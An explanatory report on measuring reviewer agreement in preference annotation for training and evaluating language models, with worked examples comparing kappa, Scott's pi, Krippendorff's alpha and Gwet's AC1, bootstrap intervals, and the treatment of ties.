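# Measuring reviewer agreement in preference annotation and analysing disagreement by language and task

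## Preference annotation and the reasons for measuring agreement

In preference annotation, people compare two or more AI answers to the same prompt and judge which is better. Companies and researchers use these judgements to train language models and to compare finished ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) calls such data essential to both uses.

People who compare the same two answers often prefer different ones. In the first large datasets, two judges agreed about 63% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements come from carelessness, and others from vague instructions, answers that are about equally good, or differences in what people want. Measuring agreement is usually the first step towards identifying the cause.

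### From prompt to stored label

A pair is a prompt with two answers, called candidates. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail how pairs were labeled for a dataset of more than 40,000 pairs released by the chip company NVIDIA. They took prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and collected answers from 17 language models, using two different models for each prompt. Three to five people then judged each pair independently. The literature calls these people annotators, labelers or raters; this report calls them all reviewers. A model judge is a language model that does the judging in a person's place.

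Reviewers work from a rubric, the written instructions and criteria for judging. Under the HelpSteer3 rubric, they consider, for example, whether code has enough comments to be readable. They are encouraged to check claims on the web but may not consult a language model. Each reviewer either picks a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marks both answers as invalid, and then writes a sentence or two of justification. The recorded choice is the preference label, and the score's distance from zero is the preference strength.

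The candidate answers should appear in random order, because a reviewer may favour whichever comes first. Averaging all the signed scores gives a rough check for this bias. In HelpSteer3 the average was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95, so any such bias was tiny.

Wang and colleagues combine several reviewers' scores into one by averaging the three that lie closest together and rounding the result. If five reviewers give +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, the closest three are +2, +2 and +1, their average is 1.67, and the stored label is +2. The label does not show that two of the five preferred the other answer. The procedure also discards a pair if any reviewer found neither answer valid, or if the closest three scores span more than two points. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement on the data that remained after this cleaning, and they attribute it partly to the cleaning.

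Other projects collect far less overlap. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent most pairs to a single reviewer, which buys more labels for the same money. They could measure agreement among reviewers only because they drew 10–20% of each reviewer's questions from a shared pool.

### How labels train and rank models

A reward model is a language model that developers retrain to output a single number for a prompt and an answer, higher for answers that reviewers would choose. For each labelled pair, Stiennon and colleagues minimized the loss

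$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the reviewer chose, y_l is the answer the reviewer rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If they differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. A second round of training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

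If 70% of labels favour candidate A, the best-fitting gap between the two candidates' reward scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every reviewer slightly prefers A but sometimes picks B, or 70% of reviewers firmly prefer A and the other 30% firmly prefer B. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticise current practice in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* because a single reward score does not record that people disagreed.

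For evaluation, analysts count the same labels as wins and losses between systems. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and found that reviewers preferred its largest version to the older GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). To compare many systems, analysts usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a strength and applies the same logistic function to the difference between two strengths to predict how often one system beats the other. Elo scores, familiar from chess, express these strengths on another scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

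Careless labels pull every win rate towards 50%. If a fifth of the labels were coin flips, a system that attentive reviewers prefer 70% of the time would appear to win only 66%. A bias that all the reviewers share is worse because it can rank the wrong system first, even when agreement is high.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which other reviewers would give the same label to the same pair under the same rubric. Validity is the degree to which the label measures what the project set out to measure. Agreement is evidence of reliability only. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement.

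Reviewers can agree completely and still choose a false answer. Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) discusses a test pair in which the prompt asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits that it does not know and suggests a web search. The other gives several tidy paragraphs, cites a government website, and states that there are 270 electors. (There are 538; 270 is the number needed to win.) The company's reward models strongly preferred the false answer. If five reviewers all chose it without checking the figure, agreement would be 100%, and the label would teach a model to sound informed. An answer that declines to help is arguably a poor winner, but the reviewers might still choose the longer answer over a short, correct one.

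Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used instructions hidden from the reviewers to make models answer the same kinds of request in an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors overall, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with the ordinary tone, while the researchers found fewer. Yet in an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers' agreement with each other about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, a level Hosking and colleagues call good. The researchers who set up the experiment also supplied its expert labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but this is unlikely to explain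 its direction.

Citations seem to influence readers in a similar way. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web. In a subset of roughly 800 conversations, citations that supported the attached claim were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but so were irrelevant citations, almost as strongly (0.273). The votes may be a sound measure of what users like, but they fail as a measure of how well-sourced an answer is. In contrast, Hou and colleagues found that researchers who judged answers to scientific questions, with access to the cited sources, favoured a wider spread of sources but fewer citations overall. Access to the sources may explain the difference, though the judges, questions and statistical controls also differed.

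Reviewers can be consistently wrong through misunderstanding as well as inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when that isn't the project's intended meaning. Such a reviewer can give the same answer every time, and a team trained on the same misreading would have high agreement.

### Agreement in the first large datasets

Later work tends to compare its figures with those from three papers published in 2020 and 2022. All three report raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges gave the same label to the same item. (Chance-corrected agreement rescales this so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.) The kinds of people compared differed across the papers.

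| Dataset | Who was compared with whom | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries of Reddit posts | Hired reviewers with researchers | 77% ± 2 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% ± 4 |
| | Hired reviewers with each other, on the training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, requests sent to OpenAI's models | Reviewers who produced training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
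| | Separate reviewers who produced none, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues, open conversation | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

In the summarization figures, hired reviewers agreed with the researchers four points more often than the researchers agreed with each other, but the margins are one standard error, and a gap of that size is well within the noise. The difficulty of the pairs mattered more, with agreement between researchers rising from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but that figure reflects adjudication, the settling of disagreements by discussion or by a further judgement. It does not measure reliability, because the judgements were no longer independent. The rates exclude every comparison in which either party expressed indifference.

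The agreement rates of InstructGPT's two annotator groups differ by more than their margins of error, which in that paper are 95% intervals. The group with the higher rate had not taken the screening test that the other group had to pass. The two groups may have judged somewhat different material. Either way, the result is a reason not to grade annotators by their agreement.

Anthropic's 63% agreement is the lowest figure and the easiest to misread. Bai and colleagues called it poor and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. The sample had only about 320 examples, so sampling error alone could shift the figure by about five points either way. They also largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant and did not select them based on agreement. The crowdworkers wrote the prompts, so they knew what they wanted from the answer, while a researcher reading the exchange afterwards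 had to guess. Miroyan and colleagues raise the same point about their own data, where experts matched the original users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

These three figures come from past projects with a narrow scope. The summaries were in English, more than 96% of InstructGPT's data was English, and Anthropic recruited its main crowdworkers in the United States. None of the figures is a sensible target for a multilingual project or for one on a different task.

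### Four sources of disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides the causes of disagreement into noise and signal, while *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides them into data, task and annotator factors. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) lists five sources of annotation problems. For preference data, the practical way to divide the causes is into the rubric, the reviewers, the candidates and real differences in preference, because each needs to be handled differently.

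A rubric causes disagreement when it leaves "better" undefined or requires one verdict on two qualities that conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared a single overall preference with separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The gain is useful, but part of it may come from no longer asking reviewers to weigh helpfulness against safety. Developers must instead decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

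Reviewers get tired, misread, click the wrong button, or answer without having an opinion. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the same person scored an answer that only repeated the prompt at 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. A difference in values cannot explain that gap. The relevant measure is self-consistency, which is how often a reviewer gives the same label when shown the same pair again.

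Reviewers sometimes disagree because of the candidates themselves. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one pair of summaries that split its reviewers 11 to 11 and another on which the vote was unanimous. If the summaries in the first pair are about equally good, a better rubric or a more careful team might do little to reduce the disagreement. The prompt can also cause disagreement, for instance when it allows two readings and each candidate answers a different one, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) documents.

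The remaining disagreement comes from people who understand the rubric, read carefully and see a clear difference between the candidates, but still choose differently. For example, one may want a brisk answer while another wants the reasoning. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" for such cases because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Treating these labels as errors, or discarding them by majority vote, loses accurate information about the people the model will serve.

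Agreement rates alone cannot separate these sources. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides a reviewer's view of an item into a part that everyone shares and a stable personal departure from it, then adds the error the reviewer makes in expressing that view. With one label per reviewer and item, the personal departure cannot be distinguished from the error. Having the same reviewer label some pairs again helps to separate them, since a stable view should recur and a slip usually will not. Repetition cannot show whether a stable departure is a real preference or a consistent misreading of the rubric.

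The difficulty grows when the disagreement is systematic, meaning that it follows a language, task, criterion or reviewer and would recur if the work were repeated. If agreement is 75% in the English part of a dataset and 60% in the Korean part, the Korean rubric may be a poor translation, the Korean reviewers may have had less training, the Korean candidate responses may be closer in quality, or Korean readers may be more divided in what they want. Anchor items, which are pairs that every group of reviewers judges, can rule out the explanation that the groups saw different material, but only if translation has not changed the pairs.

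## Raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance

Every project should report raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers gave the same label, because anyone can understand and check it. However, two people who never read the answers would still agree on many pairs, and raw agreement does not show how many. Since the 1950s statisticians have proposed corrections that subtract an estimate of the agreement expected by chance. They define chance differently, and for preference data the choice of correction can move the result from 0.19 to 0.62 for the same set of judgements.

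With more than two reviewers, raw agreement is an average over every possible pairing of reviewers. If $n_i$ people label item i, and $n_{ik}$ of them give it label k, the agreement on that item is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{n_i(n_i-1)}$$

and the overall figure, $p_o$, is the average of $P_i$ over all items. The scale takes some getting used to. When five reviewers split 4 to 1, six of the ten pairings match, so agreement on that item is 60%. A 3–2 split scores only 40%, although a majority vote would store it as a win for one answer.

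### How the coefficients define chance

Nearly all the corrected coefficients have the same form:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

The simplest version is the S coefficient of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein (1954), which assumes that every label is equally likely. With q labels, $p_e$ is 1/q. With two labels, S is $2p_o - 1$, so the 63% to 77% agreement in the first large preference datasets corresponds to S values of 0.26 to 0.54.

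Scott's pi, from 1955, estimates chance from the labels people actually gave. It pools both reviewers' labels, finds the share $\bar{p}_k$ that each label has in the pool, and sets

$$p_e = \sum_k \bar{p}_k^2$$

which is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool match. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, keeps the two reviewers' totals apart:

$$p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\, p_{Bk}$$

Here $p_{Ak}$ is the share of reviewer A's labels that are k, and $p_{Bk}$ is the same for reviewer B. Cohen defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their own label rates but assigned labels without regard to the item. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* compares the two formulas and notes that Cohen's allows the reviewers' label rates to differ, while Scott's assumes they are the same.

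Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, combines the average of $P_i$ with the pooled chance term, so it works for any number of reviewers. Different people may label different items, but every item must have the same number of labels. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn from the pool without replacement. For unordered labels, the distance between two labels is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Other distance functions suit ordered labels, as does weighted Cohen's kappa. Because alpha depends on the distance function, an alpha value means little unless the analyst also reports which function was used. Items may have different numbers of labels, but an item with only one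 label is excluded because it has no second label to compare.

The newest coefficient in common use is AC1. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, offered it as a more stable alternative to pi and kappa, which can give strange results when one label dominates. Its chance term is

$$p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \bar{p}_k(1-\bar{p}_k)$$

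With two labels, Gwet's chance term reduces to $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the pooled share of either label. Gwet assumes that reviewers guess on some items and not on others, and treats uneven label totals as evidence that they rarely guessed. The estimated rate of guessing is $4\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, which is 1 when the totals are even and 0 when everyone always gives the same label. The chance term is half of this rate because reviewers who guess between two labels match half the time.

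| Coefficient | Source of chance agreement | Reviewers per item | Allows missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | Equal shares for all labels | Two or more | No |
| Scott's pi | Both reviewers' labels, pooled | Two | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Each reviewer's own totals | Two | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | All reviewers' labels, pooled | Two or more, same number for every item | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All labels, pooled, drawn without replacement | Two or more | Yes |
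| Gwet's AC1 | All labels, pooled, as an estimate of guessing | Two or more | Yes |

A formula that allows missing labels can still give a biased result. If reviewers skip the pairs they find hardest, every coefficient in the table will be higher than it should be.

James states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when there are two reviewers, unordered labels and no gaps. This is wrong. Alpha pools the reviewers' labels, so its counterpart is Scott's pi. If π is Scott's coefficient and N is the total number of labels, then in this case

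$$\alpha = \pi + \frac{1-\pi}{N}$$

and the second term vanishes as the data grow. Cohen's kappa matches them only when the two reviewers use each label equally often. Suppose reviewer A chooses the new model on 80 of 100 pairs and reviewer B on 50. They both choose it on 50 pairs, both reject it on 20, and on the other 30 only A chooses it. Raw agreement is 70%. Pi and alpha are both 0.34, but Cohen's kappa is 0.40.

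Kappa is higher because its estimate of chance agreement takes the difference between A's and B's habits as given. Their differing totals reduce chance agreement from 54.5% to 50%, so the same 70% raw agreement gives a higher coefficient. This is defensible if the project concerns only these two people and their habits are of no interest. But most preference projects combine labels from a changing team, where the next label might come from someone like A or someone like B, so a systematic difference between them is a problem. The pooled coefficients describe the data better for those projects.

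### One set of judgements, three values

Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on 100 prompts. Two reviewers see each pair of answers side by side without knowing which model wrote which. Both choose the new model on 67 pairs and the old one on 7, so raw agreement is 74%. On 13 of the remaining pairs only the first reviewer chooses the new model, and on the other 13 only the second does.

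An analyst could record each choice by model, as "new" or "old", which gives each reviewer 80 "new" labels and 20 "old" ones. The analyst could instead record each choice by the answer's position, as "left" or "right". This example assumes that the new model was on the left in exactly half of the pairs, and that those pairs are spread evenly over the different outcomes. The two reviewers then agree on left 37 times, agree on right 37 times, and disagree 26 times, 13 in each direction. Each reviewer has 50 "left" labels and 50 "right" ones.

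| Coding | Coefficient | Chance agreement | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By model | Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 | 0.06 / 0.32 | 0.19 |
| By model | AC1 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.68 | 0.62 |
| By screen position | Kappa, pi or AC1 | 0.50 | 0.24 / 0.50 | 0.48 |

Raw agreement is the same whether choices are labelled by model name or by screen position, since two reviewers who chose the same answer also chose the same side of the screen. Only kappa's chance term changes, because it is calculated from the label totals. When the labels are model names, the totals reflect the reviewers' shared preference for the new model, so kappa discounts the agreement that preference produces. That agreement counts in full when the labels are screen positions, because the new model was on the left half the time and the preference doesn't show in the totals.

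The 0.48 measures how much more these reviewers agree than two people choosing at random would. The 0.19 measures whether they agree about which pairs are exceptions, given that both usually prefer the new model. They agree a little about the exceptions: when one reviewer chose the old model, the other did so 35% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from the totals alone. AC1's 0.62 is meant to be the rate of agreement after excluding lucky guesses, and it depends on Gwet's assumption that an 80–20 split in the totals indicates less guessing than an even split.

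Coding by position can also expose a fault that coding by model hides. If two reviewers each click the left answer 80% of the time, at random and without reading, they agree on 68% of pairs. When their choices are coded by position, kappa is 0, as it should be. If the same choices are coded by model, with the order balanced, each model gets half of them and kappa is 0.36. Two reviewers who always clicked left would have a kappa of 1 when coded by model.

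The choice of coding should depend on how the labels will be used. Coding by position is better for checking whether reviewers are reading and broadly want the same things. To find out whether the labels carry information about individual prompts, beyond the fact that one system usually wins, an analyst needs to code by model. This is barely possible in many training datasets. The HelpSteer3 pairs, for example, came from 17 models in changing combinations, so there is no constant "new" and "old" to record. A published kappa for preference data is hard to interpret unless the publication states the coding.

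### High agreement with a kappa near zero

*Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI*, a study of how consistently three people read spinal scans, describes two well-known "paradoxes" of kappa. First, when one label dominates, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Second, when reviewers' totals are unbalanced, kappa can be higher than it would be with more balanced totals, as in the example of reviewers A and B above.

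Three studies from 2026 contain real examples of the first problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants recognise when a user's remembered preference applies. Two people independently checked 200 of its items, each consisting of one request in two situations. *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALQUE, a benchmark that contrasts natural phrasing with phrasing translated word for word from another language. For each language, two native speakers said which version they preferred. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026), native speakers judged whether translated lines of dialogue met the items on a checklist.

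| Study | What the reviewers judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Does the preference apply here? | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| | Is the request natural and answerable? | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| | Do the two situations form a properly controlled contrast? | 99.5% | 0 |
| Nakai and colleagues | Natural phrasing preferred, English | 78% | 0.556 |
| | The same, Portuguese | 86% | 0.451 |
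| | The same, Japanese | 86% | 0.610 |
| | The same, Japanese control set | 70% | 0 |
| Haznitrama and Oh | Checklist item met, Indonesian | 70.0% | 0.093 |
| | The same, Bengali | 68.6% | 0.125 |
| | The same, Korean | 77.2% | 0.280 |

The first two studies use Cohen's kappa and the third uses Fleiss' kappa. Only the CALQUE labels are preferences between two texts, but the arithmetic is the same for the other labels.

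The first two rows come from the same two people reviewing the same 400 situations. Their raw agreement differs by only 1.5 points, but their kappas are very different. Each test item had one situation where the preference should apply and one where it should not, so the labels for whether it applied were close to evenly split. On whether the request was answerable, one reviewer accepted 397 situations and the other 394, and they rejected none of the same ones. Chance agreement on that question was 97.77%, slightly above the observed 97.75%.

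The value of −0.010 gives no evidence that the two reviewers could agree on what a bad request looks like, but it doesn't show that they were careless. Only nine of the 800 labels were rejections, so there was very little to go on. A project that needs to know whether reviewers can spot bad requests would have to show them more bad requests.

A kappa of exactly 0 can be even less informative. If one reviewer gives the same label every time, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so Cohen's kappa is 0 whatever the other reviewer does. This happened twice in the table. In the PairPref check, one reviewer accepted all 200 contrasts and the other accepted 199. In the Japanese control set, the first reviewer had chosen the material so that the natural phrasing was always preferable, and the second reviewer disagreed on 15 of 50 pairs. Kappa is 0 in both cases, although the first two reviewers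 were nearly unanimous and the other two had a disagreement worth investigating. Kappa is undefined when both reviewers use the same label throughout, as they did when Lu and colleagues asked whether the stored preferences were still valid.

The CALQUE figures also show that raw agreement and kappa can rank groups differently. Portuguese and Japanese have the same raw agreement but kappas of 0.45 and 0.61, and English has lower raw agreement than Portuguese but a higher kappa. Nakai and colleagues attribute part of the variation in kappa to differences in label distribution between languages. With only 50 pairs per language, sampling error could account for much of the rest.

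Haznitrama and Oh give a similar explanation for their own low kappas. Their reviewers answered "yes" on 79–80% of items, which puts chance agreement at about 67–68%, and they conclude that kappa is deflated and that the reviewers were not working at random. The second conclusion is reasonable, but the first understates how weak the Indonesian agreement was. Two people who said "yes" to 80% of items while ignoring their content would agree 68% of the time, and the Indonesian reviewers agreed 70% of the time. When one of them answered "no", another did so only about a quarter of the time, against a base rate of a fifth. Unlike the PairPref check, this one had plenty of exceptions to the usual answer, and the reviewers seldom agreed on them.

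A likely reason for the low kappa is that the reviewers saw the translation and the checklist but not the original line. They judged that between 18% and 43% of the recurring checklist questions needed knowledge of the original. If so, the low kappa reflected a problem with the set-up of the task, and dismissing it as a paradox would mean missing that problem.

### Does AC1 repair kappa?

Gwet's argument for AC1 starts from the claim that kappa's chance term can be too large. Two people guessing between two labels match half the time, so agreement by guessing should never exceed 0.5, yet kappa's chance term can rise almost to 1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applies this argument to psychiatric diagnosis. For one personality disorder, four pairs of clinicians had raw agreement between 88% and 100%. Their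 kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1, while their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1. The paper recommends AC1 because its values stay in line with raw agreement. Xie (2013) also argues that AC1 is better for unordered labels.

The point about guessing applies especially to preference data. If the order of the answers is random and reviewers do not know which model wrote which, they cannot choose the new model 80% of the time by guessing. The chance term of 0.68 in the worked example is therefore not a believable estimate of how often reviewers would agree by luck.

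A chance agreement of 0.32 is not very believable either. It is calculated from the label totals, which in a comparison of two models depend mainly on how good the models are. Suppose raw agreement stays at 74% while the new model improves. AC1 is 0.48 when the models are evenly matched, 0.62 when the new model gets 80% of the labels, and 0.66 when it gets 87%, the highest share possible with that much disagreement. AC1 rises because one model got better, even though the reviewers are no more consistent. Kappa, with labels coded by model, instead falls from 0.48 to −0.15 over the same range.

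This mirror image arises because, with two labels, AC1's chance agreement and Scott's always add up to 1, as 0.32 and 0.68 do. AC1 therefore subtracts, as chance agreement, the rate of chance disagreement under Scott's pi. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* (2025), a study of growth marks in milk teeth, describes AC1 as using an expected rate of disagreement.

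As a result, AC1 can be well above 0 even when two sets of labels are unrelated. If two reviewers each give one label 80% of the time, independently and at random, they agree on 68% of items, kappa is 0, and AC1 is 0.53. If they give that label 95% of the time, AC1 is about 0.9. For the PairPref question about answerable requests, where the reviewers had no rejection in common, AC1 is 0.98.

Two people who both say "acceptable" 95% of the time do agree that most items are acceptable, and a defender of AC1 could reasonably want a measure of agreement to reflect that. Kappa measures something different, so AC1 is better understood as a separate statistic than as a repaired kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) lists AC1's lower sensitivity to skewed labels as an advantage, but warns that its values cannot be compared with kappa's.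 The study of milk teeth reports both statistics for the same reason.

For comparisons of two answers, using AC1 is often a simpler solution. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write in regional varieties of English. Two reviewers for each variety then read 25 pairs of answers and chose the answer in each pair that sounded more dialectal, or called a tie. In a comparison of two models for Northern British English, raw agreement was 72%, kappa was 0.27 and AC1 was 0.66. Painter and colleagues made AC1 their main statistic because one outcome dominated several of the comparisons.

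That dominance appears only when the labels are model names. Of the 50 votes in this comparison, about 39 went to one model and 7 to the other, and 4 were ties. If the analysts had instead recorded left, right and tie, and each model had appeared equally often on each side, the same votes would have given a kappa of about 0.51 and an AC1 of about 0.61. This removes most of the gap between the coefficients, and the analyst no longer has to choose between two doubtful estimates of how often people guess. The kappa based on model names is still worth reporting alongside the one based on sides, for readers interested in the cases where the dominant model did not win.

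### Confidence intervals from resampling whole prompts

An agreement figure from 100 pairs would come out differently with another 100. The usual way to estimate by how much is the bootstrap, which treats the collected data as a stand-in for all the data the project might have collected. For preference labels it works as follows:

1. Draw prompts at random from the dataset, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Some prompts will appear twice or more and others not at all.
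2. Keep everything attached to each drawn prompt, meaning all its pairs and all the labels on them.
3. Recompute the coefficient from scratch, including the chance term.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Step 2 matters because labels on the same prompt tend to be correlated. If a prompt is ambiguous, reviewers may disagree on every pair of answers to it. Drawing single labels or pairs would treat these related observations as independent and make the interval too narrow. For example, a dataset might have 100 pairs, four for each of 25 prompts. In the worst case, reviewers either agree on all four pairs for a prompt or disagree on all four. The dataset then holds only 25 independent observations, and the correct interval is twice as wide as one that treats all 100 pairs as independent.

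Lu and colleagues followed the same principle. Each of their test items contributed two related situations, so they resampled whole items 5,000 times. On whether a preference applied, the 95% interval was 98.25% to 100% for raw agreement and 0.965 to 1 for kappa.

Few projects will have intervals that tight. In the worked example of 100 pairs, assuming one pair per prompt, the 95% interval for raw agreement runs from about 65% to 83%. The position-coded kappa of 0.48 has an interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.65, and the model-coded kappa of 0.19 has one of about −0.03 to 0.41. The model-coded interval is wide because the estimate depends so much on the few pairs where somebody chose the old model. The 72% agreement in Painter and colleagues' comparison is 18 pairs out of 25, with an interval from roughly 52% to 86%. James rightly recommends intervals over p-values here, because a p-value shows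 only whether agreement differs from chance, which hardly any project needs to know.

If one label is rare, some resampled datasets will not contain it, and kappa will be undefined for them. Analysts should report how often that happened instead of leaving those datasets out without saying so.

Resampling prompts also estimates only how the figure would change with new prompts and the same reviewers. Gwet (2008), in *Variance estimation of nominal-scale inter-rater reliability with random selection of raters*, observed that the variance formulas then in the literature all allowed for the sampling of items but not of the people who label them. A project that will hire more reviewers needs to account for both. If many people have labelled overlapping items, an analyst can resample reviewers too. With two reviewers there is no good remedy, because their labels provide very little evidence of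 how much a third would differ.

### Verbal bands and replication

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values of 0 or below are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, though they recommended the scale as a useful guide.

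The 100 pairs in the worked example show how unreliable the verbal labels are. Agreement is "slight" by model-coded kappa, "moderate" by position-coded kappa and "substantial" by AC1. The interval around the model-coded kappa alone overlaps four of the six bands. The 2013 comparison of kappa and AC1 found the same problem in real diagnoses: for one pair of clinicians, kappa was 0.565 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.757 ("substantial"). The 2025 radiology review considers the bands inappropriate for AC1, and the study of milk teeth found that AC1 had no thresholds of its own.

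Even for kappa, a fixed cutoff doesn't account for the task. A kappa of 0.45 would be alarming if reviewers were checking whether an answer was in French, but it might be about the highest achievable if they were choosing between two competent short stories. A cutoff also creates a bad incentive, because a project can raise its agreement by dropping difficult pairs.

James describes an alternative from Wong and colleagues (2021), who argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and propose using replication, a second attempt at the same work, as the benchmark. One way to do this is to recruit a second team independently, give it the same rubric and a sample of the same pairs, and compute agreement within each team and between members of different teams, using the same coefficient and coding throughout.

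Suppose chance-corrected agreement is about 0.35 inside each of two teams and also between them. Landis and Koch would call that "fair", but because the result reproduces, the best working assumption is that 0.35 is normal for this task under this rubric. Now suppose agreement is 0.65 inside each team and 0.30 between them. Landis and Koch would call either team's agreement "substantial" if it were measured alone. But apparently each team has settled on its own reading of the rubric, or the two teams want different things. Either way, the labels depend on which team did the work.

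Replication requires a second round of labels on part of the data, done by a team that the first team has not trained. Like any other measure of agreement, it cannot detect errors that all reviewers make because the rubric is wrong.

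## Ties, strength of preference and comparisons among several candidates

Most of the calculations so far assume that a reviewer picks one of two answers. Many projects also let reviewers call a tie, say how much better the winner is, or compare four or more answers to the same prompt. The analyst must then decide how serious each kind of disagreement is, and these decisions can give very different agreement figures for the same labels.

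### Ties

Suppose two reviewers compare 100 pairs and may answer left, right or tie. They pick the same side on 60 pairs and opposite sides on 12. Both call a tie on 8 pairs, and only one calls a tie on the other 20. Each reviewer picks left as often as right.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie is a third label | 68 / 100 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Tie against a choice earns half a match | (68 + 10) / 100 | 78% | 0.55 |
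| Tie is half a vote for each side | (60 + 14) / 100 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Tie matches anything | 88 / 100 | 88% | 0.64 |
| Pairs with any tie dropped | 60 / 72 | 83% | 0.67 |

"Counting a tie as half" can mean two rules. One places a tie midway between left and right, so two reviewers who both choose a tie agree fully. The other splits a tie into half a vote for each side, as many win-rate tables do, so two ties count as only half a match.

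Dropping ties gives the highest kappa here because it removes 20 mismatches and only 8 matches. But the resulting 83% agreement covers only 72 of the 100 pairs, and the excluded pairs are probably the hardest. Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates, which also exclude ties, have the same limitation.

The rule for counting ties can reverse a finding. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, with two students judging each pair. The students chose between the answers, with "no preference" allowed, and at another time rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. If a tie matches only another tie, the students agreed 59% of the time in their direct choices and 54% in the choices inferred from their ratings. If a tie matches anything, agreement is higher for the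 inferred choices, at 86% against 81% for direct choices. Counting a tie against a choice as half a match puts both at 70%.

Reviewers also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists compared Chinese paintings, and their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. The three panels of specialists saw different paintings, which may explain some of the range. But two reviewers can see the same small difference and disagree only about whether it is worth reporting, so a rubric should define how small a difference counts as a tie.

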